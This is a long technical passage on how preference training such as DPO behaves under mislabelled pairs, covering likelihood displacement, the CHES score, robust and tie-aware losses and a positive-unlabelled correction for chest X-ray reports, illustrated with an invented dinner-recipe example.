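Suppose 10% of the rejected responses are valid and share no feature the model could use to tell them from the chosen ones. The margins of these pairs stay at 0, with a gradient weight of 0.5, while the margins of the clean pairs grow.

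| Margin on the clean pairs | Weight of each clean pair | Share of total weight on false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 54% |

Consider a dataset where 10% of pairs are false negatives with a weight of 0.5, and the rest are clean pairs with a margin of 2, which gives them a weight of 0.119. The false negatives contribute 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the clean pairs 0.9 × 0.119 = 0.107, so the false negatives account for 32% of the total weight. The effect on a real model could be smaller, because the weight multiplies a gradient whose size varies between pairs, and the updates from unrelated false negatives partly cancel.

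A model that can memorise the pairs will also separate the false negatives. If their margin reaches 1 while the clean pairs are at 2, their share of the weight falls from 32% to 20%. By then the model has learned a preference the builder didn't want. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1 means the soup has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely relative to the curry. That figure applies to the exact wording of the soup recipe, and the effect on other soup recipes could be much smaller.

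One-sided noise can also be impossible to detect from the margins. If all the chosen responses come from one model and all the rejected ones from another, the language model can use style to tell chosen from rejected as quickly in the false-negative pairs as in the clean ones. The two kinds of pair then have similar margins, and the false negatives' share of the weight stays near 10%.

### How both responses can become less likely

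In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO reached a margin of 1 by raising the chickpea curry's log-probability by 5 and lowering the chicken curry's by 5. Lowering the chickpea curry's log-probability by 5 and the chicken curry's by 15 gives the same margin and the same loss. The second case is an example of likelihood displacement, in which both recipes become less likely and responses outside the pair become more likely.

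Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, attribute this to the outsized influence of the rejected response. The slope of the loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, so a small change to the rejected response's probability affects the loss four times as much as an equal change to the chosen one's. If the rejected response falls to 0.01 and the chosen one stays at 0.4, the ratio is 40. Training can bring the loss towards zero by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever positive probability the chosen response has.

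Cho and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, and those of the rejected responses fell faster. A hundred passes is far more than builders normally use, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction in which the loss moves log-probabilities than of how far they fall in an ordinary run. But *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that after a single pass over TL;DR, a set of summaries, a significant portion of the 92,900 chosen responses had become much less likely under an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

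*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Ren and Sutherland, the squeezing effect, in which pushing down rejected responses concentrates probability on the token that is already most likely at each position. If the starting model is most likely to suggest peanut noodles for dinner, pushing down the soup could therefore make peanut noodles more common, even if no pair mentions them.

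Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response, can keep that probability from falling. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used such a term, and the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed between −0.072 and 0.052, while that of the rejected responses fell to −14.2. Almost all of the margin came from pushing the rejected responses down. The supervised term doesn't prevent this from happening to valid responses that were wrongly marked as rejected.

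### When the two responses are very similar

Likelihood displacement can do serious damage even when every label is right. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unintentional Unalignment* by asking models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. The researchers first gave the models brief supervised training on the chosen word, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one chosen and one rejected word. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

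| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The change in the last row is harmless because the words that became more likely mean the same as the chosen one. In the other rows, training on two words with similar meanings also made words with the opposite meaning more likely.

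This happens because of how a language model scores the next token. At each position, the model computes a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. To score a token, it multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching number in that token's own list and adds up the products. It then converts the scores to probabilities. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" list minus the "Never" list. In an invented example, the first number stands for agreement and the second for mildness. "No" is (−2, 1) and "Never" is (−2, −1), so the difference is (0, 2). The disagreement that both words express cancels out, leaving only mildness. The next table shows the effect of moving the embedding by one tenth of that difference, with the token lists held fixed.

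| Word | List | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | +0.2 | 60% | 58.8% |
| Never | (−2, −1) | −0.2 | 5% | 3.3% |
| Yes | (2, 1.5) | +0.3 | 35% | 37.9% |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both because it is the mildest of the three.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of this risk, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

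$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset. CHES uses embeddings that the model computes with the context included, whereas the usual similarity filter embeds the responses alone.

To test the CHES score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Ranking the groups by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. The chosen responses became much less likely in the highest-scoring groups and more likely in the lowest-scoring ones. Two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

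CHES has the same weakness as a similarity threshold when the aim is to remove false negatives. If we treat the invented dinner vectors as the summed embeddings, the chicken curry scores 1, the cashew curry −3, the soup −12 and the router instructions −25. A CHES filter would remove the two harmful curries first and keep the soup. The score also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, so the researchers filtered data with a length-adjusted version.

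### When most of the rejected responses are valid

Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which most of the rejected responses were false negatives. They wanted to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other responses, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. In those pairs, the rejected response was also acceptable for the dataset's purpose.

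DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on pairs with two refusals also lowered the refusal rate. Choosing the preferred refusal at random gave similar results, so the drop didn't depend on the reward model favouring one kind of refusal. In reward model training, random labels on ties mostly shrink the margins, whereas under DPO every such pair pushes down the probability of the rejected refusal, and the probability of the chosen one can fall with it.

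Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rate. Adding a supervised term also prevented it, but the filter raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. The filter worked here because the false negatives resembled the chosen responses, so pairs of two refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one refusal and one answer. If judge labels are available for each response, ties can also be removed directly. For dinners, where a valid alternative may look nothing like the gold answer, checking the constraints is more reliable than using CHES.

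### Small edits and shared words

*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) suggested that pairs whose responses differ by only a few edits cause displacement. The ranking experiment didn't support edit distance as a general predictor. However, the UltraFeedback responses were mostly written independently, so even the closest pairs may differ more than a gold answer and a deliberately edited copy do. The 1.1% win rate after DPO on near-copies with two swapped tokens is a reason to keep testing edited data.

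The position of an edit matters because a language model predicts each word from the words before it. The chickpea and cashew curries are identical up to "serve with rice", so those shared words cancel exactly in the loss. The chosen response then ends, while the rejected one continues with "and a handful of cashews". The model can lower its loss by learning to leave out the cashews for this family, but also by learning to stop after "rice" whatever would have followed. A second pair in which the chosen recipe ends with "and a spoonful of yoghurt" would rule out the broader lesson.

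The chicken curry differs from the chosen response in the middle, and the same thirteen words follow in both, from "and a tin of tomatoes" to "serve with rice". DPO trains the model to make those words more likely after the chickpeas and less likely after the chicken. In *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that such shared content gives the model conflicting signals, which can cancel out and weaken what it learns from the pair.

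Their method gives less weight to tokens with a close match in the other response. If a token's similarity score $S$ is above a cut-off learned during training, the token's weight is $(1-S)^2$. They report gains over DPO of up to 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.0 on Arena-Hard. Their training also includes a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, so the gains can't all be credited to the lower weight on matching tokens.

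The rule could give too little weight to words that break a constraint. Changing the simmering time from "fifteen" to "fifty" minutes makes dinner late, but the two number words probably have similar embeddings. If their similarity score were 0.9, the word that makes the rejected answer worse would get a weight of 0.01. A builder who uses token weights with edited answers can instead mark the edited words and keep their weight at 1.

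### Dropping similar pairs or using them differently

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured closeness by the gap between the ratings language models gave the two responses. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback had a gap below 1 point. They divided the dataset into three groups by rating gap and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Training on the pairs with small gaps progressed more slowly, reached smaller margins and led to lower win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

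To fix this, they first ran DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, then trained the model to imitate the chosen responses from the other 7,387 pairs, whose gaps were below 0.5. This outperformed DPO on three benchmarks. The method also suits data with false negatives, because imitation ignores the rejected response. The model can learn from the chickpea curry without learning to avoid the soup. But when the rejected response is the cashew curry, imitation doesn't teach the model to avoid nuts. That pair stays in the DPO stage only if the rating accounts for the allergy, because a rating of general recipe quality wouldn't put the cashew curry far below the gold answer.

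Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also object to discarding close pairs. They call a pair "noisy" if its two responses have similar probabilities under the reference model, whether or not the label is wrong. Their method makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It then combines the results into an update. The method may recover useful information from the cashew pair, but it still lowers the probability of a wrongly rejected soup.

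### What theory says about noisy labels

Some mathematical results suggest that DPO can tolerate many wrong labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a guarantee for DPO and several related losses. It rests on the following assumptions:

- Each label is flipped at random with probability $\epsilon$. A variant draws the labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that close pairs get more errors.
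- The prompts fall into two equal groups. One word is the right answer for the first group, and another word is right for the second.
- The model's embeddings of each group cluster around a central direction, and the two directions are far enough apart.
- Training stops after a limited number of steps, before the model has fitted the data completely.

Let $N$ be the number of pairs and $\gamma$ a measure of how tightly the embeddings cluster. With high probability, the model's error rate on new pairs stays close to zero as long as

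$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $C$ is a constant that the informal statement of the theorem leaves unspecified. If $C$ were 1, then with 1,000 pairs and $\gamma = 2$ the guarantee would hold for up to 33% flipped labels. With looser clusters, at $\gamma = 1/8$, it would hold for no error rate at 1,000 pairs and for up to 32% at 100,000. More data helps, and it helps most where the clusters are loose.

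Im and Li found the same trend in Llama models. They used statements about two behaviours, a willingness to make acausal trades and a desire to remove safety precautions, and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, the centres of the two groups were 18.3 apart for the first behaviour and 5.1 apart for the second, and accuracy on the first held until a larger share of labels was flipped. The instruction-tuned version separated the groups more widely for both behaviours and was more robust. A builder can therefore measure separation before training, but has to use the model that will be trained.

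None of this covers a dataset in which valid alternatives always lose, so a false negative rate of 12% is different from $\epsilon = 0.12$. The theorem also covers only how often the model ranks a new pair correctly. A model could rank every pair correctly even if the chosen responses became less likely and it stopped producing the valid alternatives.

### When the reference model favours the rejected response

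In many pairs, the reference model already gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, even when the reference model had already had preference training.

DPO can lose interest in such pairs too early. Let $d$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Suppose $d$ is −3 under the reference model and training has raised it to −1. With $\beta = 1$, the margin is −1 − (−3) = 2, so the weight has dropped to 0.12. Yet the model is still more likely to write the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues change the loss so that any negative $d_{\text{ref}}$ counts as 0:

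$$m = \beta\big(d_\theta - \max(0, d_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

In the example, the margin becomes −1 and the weight becomes 0.73, about six times as large. This change alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rates of two Llama 3 models by an average of 4.7 percentage points over DPO.

Whether the extra weight helps depends on why the reference model favours the rejected response. If the model habitually adds nuts to curries, the pair is a hard negative and the extra weight is appropriate. The extra weight does more harm if the model gives the soup a high probability because soup is a sensible dinner, since the pair then contains a false negative. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify noise where the reference model is right and the label is wrong. Im and Li mention a method by Kong and colleagues (2024) that uses the same kind of signal in the opposite way, comparing how improbable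 each response is under a model and using the difference to detect and correct wrong labels.

Length is another possible cause. Every added word lowers a response's total log-probability, so a reference model can assign the soup recipe a higher log-probability than the curry recipe only because the soup recipe has 20 words and the curry recipe has 24. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens removes much of this effect.

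The builder can find out by auditing the two groups separately. Suppose 20% of the rejected responses are valid among the 45% of pairs where the reference model disagrees with the label, and 5% are valid among the rest. The overall rate is then about 12%, as in the earlier audit example, but three quarters of the false negatives are in the group that would get the extra weight. The builder then needs to screen that group before changing the loss. If the rates are about the same in both groups, disagreement is a poor predictor of validity.

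### Signs to watch during training

The training loss and the average margin can improve while the chosen responses become less likely, so the builder should track the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the implied reward of the chosen responses under DPO rose briefly and then fell to about 2, while that of the rejected responses fell to about −25. The margin therefore reached about 27, and a plot of the margin alone would not have shown that the chosen reward fell. An average can also hide a group of badly affected responses, which a histogram of $\Delta(x,y_c)$ will show.

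A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is a reason to check what the model now writes instead. The fall is harmless if the model writes the same chickpea curry in other words, but harmful if it writes peanut noodles more often. The builder can sample dinners for the test families at several points during training and count how many break a constraint.

Pairs whose margins stay near 0 are worth reading. They may contain false negatives, but also near-copies or hard negatives that the model hasn't learned yet, so deleting them automatically would remove useful hard negatives, as a strict similarity filter does. Since a model can memorise its training pairs, margins are more informative on pairs it hasn't seen. The builder can split the dataset in half, train a model on each half, and use each model to measure margins on the other half. If 40 of the 100 pairs with the smallest margins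 have a valid rejected response, compared with 12% of all pairs, reading low-margin pairs is an efficient way to find more false negatives. It will still miss those that have a large margin because the two responses differ in style.

The builder needs several good answers for each test context to detect the loss of valid alternatives. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses prompts with several human answers each, taken from two websites. It measures how likely the human answers are under the trained model, and whether the model's own responses have moved away from them in embedding space. Likelihood is the more useful measure for dinners, because embedding distance doesn't show whether a meal is safe.

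The audit provides the responses needed, as long as their contexts stay out of the training data. For each response, the builder calculates $\Delta(x,y)/|y|$, the change in log-probability per token since the start of training, and averages it over each group. The table shows invented results for two models.

| Training data | Gold answers | Other valid dinners | Wrong dinners |
|---|---|---|---|
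| Screened pairs | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Unscreened pairs | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Both models separate gold answers from wrong dinners equally well, so a test that compares only those two groups would give both models the same score. But training on unscreened pairs has pushed the other valid dinners down almost as far as the wrong ones.

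## Choosing a loss for pairs that may be wrongly labelled

Changing the loss may limit the effect of the remaining wrong labels. Researchers have proposed many losses for this, and each assumes a particular kind of error. A loss designed for one kind can worsen the effect of another.

Most of these losses are small changes to the ordinary one. Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the ordinary loss on a pair with margin $m$. If the labels were reversed, the loss would be $\ell(-m)$, and the two differ by exactly the margin:

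$$\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$$

The formulas below work for reward models and for DPO, which differ only in how they calculate the margin.

### Random flips

Suppose annotators reverse each label with the same probability $\epsilon$, whatever the pair. Label smoothing treats every label as right with probability $1-\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) + \epsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \epsilon m$$

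With DPO margins, this is called conservative DPO. The loss is lowest at the margin $m$ where $\sigma(m) = 1-\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, this margin is 2.2, and training reduces margins larger than that.

Robust DPO, by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), uses a debiased loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) - \epsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\epsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,m$$

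With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the last term is $0.125m$, so the debiased loss subtracts an eighth of the margin. Label smoothing adds a tenth of the margin to the loss, although it assumes the same kind of error. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a pair's margin up.

| Margin | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Debiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 2.2 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.225 |
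| 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 | 0.132 |

The debiased loss pushes every observed label harder because it relies on reversed labels elsewhere to cancel the excess. Suppose ten annotators compare the chickpea curry with the cashew curry, and one of them reverses the label. The average debiased loss is

$$0.9\,[\ell(m) - 0.125m] + 0.1\,[\ell(-m) + 0.125m] = \ell(m)$$

This is exactly the loss that ten correct labels would give. Label smoothing gives a different loss, which is lowest at a margin of 1.5 on the same ten labels, so it keeps the two curries in the right order but lowers the model's confidence in that order.

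For false negatives, the debiased loss is worse than the ordinary loss. It pushes the soup down harder, and gold-answer data contains no pair in which the soup is the chosen response, so nothing cancels the extra push. The debiased loss keeps pushing with a weight of at least 0.125 however large the margin becomes, whereas the ordinary loss has almost stopped pushing by a margin of 5.

Label smoothing limits the damage but doesn't remove it, because it still trains the model toward a margin of 2.2 between the curry and the soup, when the right margin is 0. It also caps the margin for the cashew curry at 2.2, though the builder wants a wide one.

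The builder can estimate the flip rate by showing raters both responses without the labels and counting how often they prefer the rejected one. The audit's false negative rate is different because it also counts valid rejected responses that are tied with the chosen one or slightly worse. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.12 because 12% of the rejected responses are valid would treat those pairs as reversed labels.

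### Symmetric losses

Some losses tolerate random flips without an estimate of how common they are. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which $\ell_s(m) + \ell_s(-m)$ equals the same constant $K$ at every margin. One example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell_s(m) = \sigma(-m)$, for which $K$ is 1. If annotators flip labels at rate $\epsilon$, the average loss on a pair is

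$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell_s(m) + \epsilon\,\ell_s(-m) = (1-2\epsilon)\,\ell_s(m) + \epsilon K$$

The label flips only shrink the loss and shift it by a constant, so as long as $\epsilon$ is below 0.5, the model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones. This isn't true of the ordinary loss, because $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ grows with the size of the margin.

The sigmoid loss gives a pair with a margin of $m$ a weight of $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.045 at a margin of −3. A pair that the model ranks firmly against its label therefore has little influence. That helps when the label is wrong, but when the label is right it makes the model's habitual mistakes harder to correct.

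Nishimori and colleagues also allow the error rate to depend on whether the first or second response is better. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of pairs in which the first response is better, $\epsilon_1$ the error rate on those pairs, and $\epsilon_2$ the error rate on the others. They use the fact that swapping the two responses also swaps the label to prove that unequal error rates are equivalent to a single rate of $\pi_1\epsilon_1 + (1-\pi_1)\epsilon_2$. In their example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators label all of those correctly but mislabel half of the remaining 20%. The equivalent error rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

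Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to those of an older model, but their noise model requires both error rates to be below 0.5. It therefore doesn't cover the one-sided noise from a pipeline that always lists the gold answer first and marks it as chosen. When the other response is better, that pipeline's label is always wrong, so the error rate for those pairs is 1. Their analysis also leaves out ties, such as the curry and the soup. The sigmoid loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin widens, just as the ordinary loss does.

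### A confidence for each label

Some annotators are more careful than others, so a single flip rate can be too crude. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and refitting the model using those estimates. Let $\eta$ be the current estimate of the share of an annotator's labels that are correct.

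1. For each pair, calculate the confidence in its label:

$$w = \frac{\sigma(m)\,\eta}{\sigma(m)\,\eta + \sigma(-m)\,(1-\eta)}$$

2. Train the model on $w\,\ell(m) + (1-w)\,\ell(-m)$, with $w$ held fixed.
3. Move each annotator's $\eta$ towards the average confidence of the labels they gave in the current batch, then repeat.

With $\eta = 0.9$, the confidences and the resulting weights are as follows.

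| Margin | Confidence in the label | Weight in RE-PO | Weight in ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| −3 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

At the start of training every margin is 0, so the method behaves like label smoothing with a flip rate of 0.1. Later it mostly ignores labels that the model strongly contradicts. In Cao and colleagues' formula, $w$ stays above $\sigma(m)$ whenever $\eta$ is above 0.5. A suspect label therefore still trains the model weakly in its original direction, and the model has to learn the right preference from other pairs. This differs from their description, in which a confidence near 0 reverses the direction of training.

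Cao and colleagues applied the method to DPO and three related losses, using Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 generally rose, by up to 7.0 percentage points. They also report gains on MultiPref, a dataset with several real annotators per comparison.

RE-PO provably finds each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. One-sided noise breaks this condition. If the model learns to rank gold answers above everything else, it agrees with all the labels, including those that reject valid alternatives. The confidences and $\eta$ then rise towards 1, and RE-PO turns into ordinary DPO.

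### Discarding labels that contradict similar examples

SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, drops suspect labels while the reward model trains. It works on single responses, each labelled as good or bad, instead of pairs. Each training step has four parts:

1. A frozen language model supplies an embedding $z_i$ for each prompt and response together, and the current reward model predicts a score $\hat r_i$.
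2. The program works out the cost of matching the label $r_i$ of each example to the prediction for every other example, and to its own:

$$C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \text{loss}(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

3. An optimal transport solver finds the cheapest overall matching between labels and predictions. It has to match only a fraction $\kappa$ of the data, so it leaves out the most expensive examples.
4. The reward model learns from the matched examples only.

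In the experiments, the best $\kappa$ was roughly 1 minus the share of wrong labels.

Suppose the data contains many safe soups labelled as good and one labelled as bad. The reward model gives all of them high scores, so the odd label fits poorly and the solver leaves it out. If every soup is labelled as bad, the reward model scores them all low, so the wrong labels fit well and the solver keeps them. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. The solver may also discard correct labels on hard negatives, such as the cashew curry, which has nearly the same embedding as the chickpea curry but the opposite label.

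To show how common noise is, the researchers ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels a model's predictions contradict, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
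| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand, so these rates only measure how often a model disagreed with the labels. The way the researchers prepared the data may also have raised the two highest rates. HH-RLHF's 321,600 labels are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in Wu's experiments, which suggests that each response was labelled separately. A good response that lost to a better one would then be labelled bad, and an accurate model would classify it as good even though the original comparison was right. The 39.0% could therefore include many false negatives and few label flips.

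### Giving ties a probability of their own

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties in the 1960s and 1970s, and Chen, Yang and colleagues, whose paper on ties came up in the first section, adapted two of these extensions to DPO. One is by Rao and Kupper and the other by Davidson. In the Rao-Kupper version, a response wins only if it is better by enough to notice:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss})$$

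The positive constant $\alpha$ sets how large a difference people overlook. With $\alpha = \log 3 \approx 1.1$, two equally good responses tie half the time, and each wins a quarter of the time. Training minimises $-\log P(\text{win})$ on pairs with a clear preference and $-\log P(\text{tie})$ on tied pairs.

For the curry and the soup, the tie loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 1.40 at 2 and 3.08 at 4. Its slope is $P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss})$, so training moves the margin back towards 0 from either side. The cashew pair keeps its ordinary label, so its margin can still grow. A loss that applies the same cap to every pair cannot treat the soup and the cashew curry differently like this.

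In translation and summarisation experiments, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that adding tied pairs made the results worse with ordinary DPO but not with the two extended versions. A builder can get a similar effect with the ordinary loss by including each tied pair twice, once in each order, since the average of the two losses is also lowest at a margin of 0.

Both approaches need somebody to identify the ties. They also control only how likely the two responses are relative to each other, so both can still become less likely.

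### A correction for one-sided noise

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a loss for labelling errors that all go in one direction. Models that write X-ray reports learn from radiologists' past reports, which often omit findings that are visible in the image. Two radiologists reread a sample of X-rays. In 14 of the 32 cases where at least one of them saw an enlarged heart, the original report hadn't mentioned it. Of the 81 X-rays whose reports didn't mention fluid around the lungs, 16 (19.8%) appeared to show some.

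To build pairs, a language model edits a draft report into two versions, one that mentions a finding and one that omits it. If the original report mentions the finding, the version with the finding is the chosen response. If the original omits the finding, ordinary DPO treats the version with the finding as rejected, which creates a false negative whenever the patient has the condition. PU-DPO, a method from Kobayashi and colleagues, instead treats original reports that omit the finding as unlabelled. It is named after positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on confirmed positives and unlabelled cases that may be positive or negative.

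Let $m$ be the score of the version with the finding minus that of the version without it, and let $\alpha$ now be the share of patients who have the condition. $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over patients with the condition, $\mathbb{E}_-$ the average over those without it, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}$ the average over everybody. With perfect labels, the loss would be

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(m)] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_-[\ell(-m)]$$

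Nobody knows which of the unlabelled patients are free of the condition, so the second term can't be computed directly. But the average over everybody combines the two groups:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell(-m)] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(-m)] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_-[\ell(-m)]$$

Solving this for the unknown term and substituting it gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PU}} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(m)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(-m)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell(-m)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell(-m)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_+[m]$$

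PU-DPO's loss first favours omitting the finding for every patient, then raises the margin for confirmed cases, which represent all patients with the condition. Robust DPO also subtracts a multiple of the margin, but it does so on every pair, according to the observed label. PU-DPO does this only on confirmed cases, so the extra term counteracts the labelling error instead of reinforcing it.

For example, if a batch has 64 patients and $\alpha$ is 0.6, about 38.4 of them have the condition. The reports mention it for 32 and miss it for 6.4. For each of these patients, the model prefers the version with the finding with probability 0.9. The missed cases push the model towards omitting the finding with a strength of 6.4 × 0.9 / 64 = 0.09, and the confirmed cases push it towards including the finding with a strength of 0.6 − 32 × 0.9 / 64 = 0.15. The difference is a push of 0.06 towards including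 the finding, the same as perfect labels would have given.

The correction rests on three assumptions:

- A finding that a report mentions is really there.
- Within each type of finding, such as a small amount of fluid on the left side, every true case has the same chance of being mentioned. The rate may differ between types.
- The builder knows $\alpha$.

To estimate $\alpha$, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell images with a mention from images without one. For each possible cut-off on the classifier's score, they divided the share of unlabelled images above it by the share of confirmed ones above it, and took the smallest ratio as their estimate of the hidden share. If 5% of the unlabelled images and 50% of the confirmed ones exceed a cut-off, at most about 10% of the unlabelled images can be hidden cases. The estimates for the CheXpert dataset ranged from 8.7% to 16.9%.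 Half of each training batch consisted of confirmed cases, so a hidden share of 10% gives an $\alpha$ of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

### How well PU-DPO worked

The researchers first took X-rays with known labels and deleted some of the mentions at random. The table gives sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whose generated report mentions it. Dr-DPO, another robust loss, reduces the influence of pairs with an unusually high loss.

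| Mentions deleted | Fluid: DPO | Fluid: Dr-DPO | Fluid: PU-DPO | Enlarged heart: DPO | Enlarged heart: Dr-DPO | Enlarged heart: PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

PU-DPO stayed close to its result with complete labels, but its reports wrongly described hearts as enlarged more often than DPO's did. With 30% of mentions deleted, the share of healthy patients whose report correctly claimed no enlargement was 0.87, compared with 0.91 for DPO. Each figure comes from a single training run, and DPO's result for fluid rose when the share of mentions deleted went from 20% to 30%, which suggests that results vary by several hundredths between runs.

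The researchers also compared PU-DPO and DPO on real reports, using three models, three conditions and two datasets. PU-DPO had the higher F1 score in 17 of the 18 comparisons and tied in the other. Most gains were small, and the largest was from 0.812 to 0.865. On 500 X-rays labelled by five radiologists, PU-DPO also found more of the conditions that the original reports had missed, though the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

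Enlarged heart was the exception on that set, because the correction found no more missed cases of it than DPO did. A statistical test showed that the reported and unreported cases looked different, which violates the second assumption. If radiologists mostly omit mild enlargements, the confirmed cases don't represent the unreported ones.

The paper gives conflicting advice on whether to err high or low when setting $\alpha$. In a test with a true value of 0.5 and a fifth of the mentions deleted, setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 gave a sensitivity of 0.69, the same as DPO. This follows from the formula, because the deletions leave confirmed cases at 40% of the data, and the loss reduces to ordinary DPO when $\alpha$ equals that share. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.6 raised sensitivity to 0.81 but lowered accuracy on healthy patients from 0.95 to 0.93. An estimate that is too low loses the benefit of the correction,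 but one that is too high favours unconfirmed claims. A low estimate is therefore safer when a wrong claim could lead to a child with a nut allergy being served nuts.

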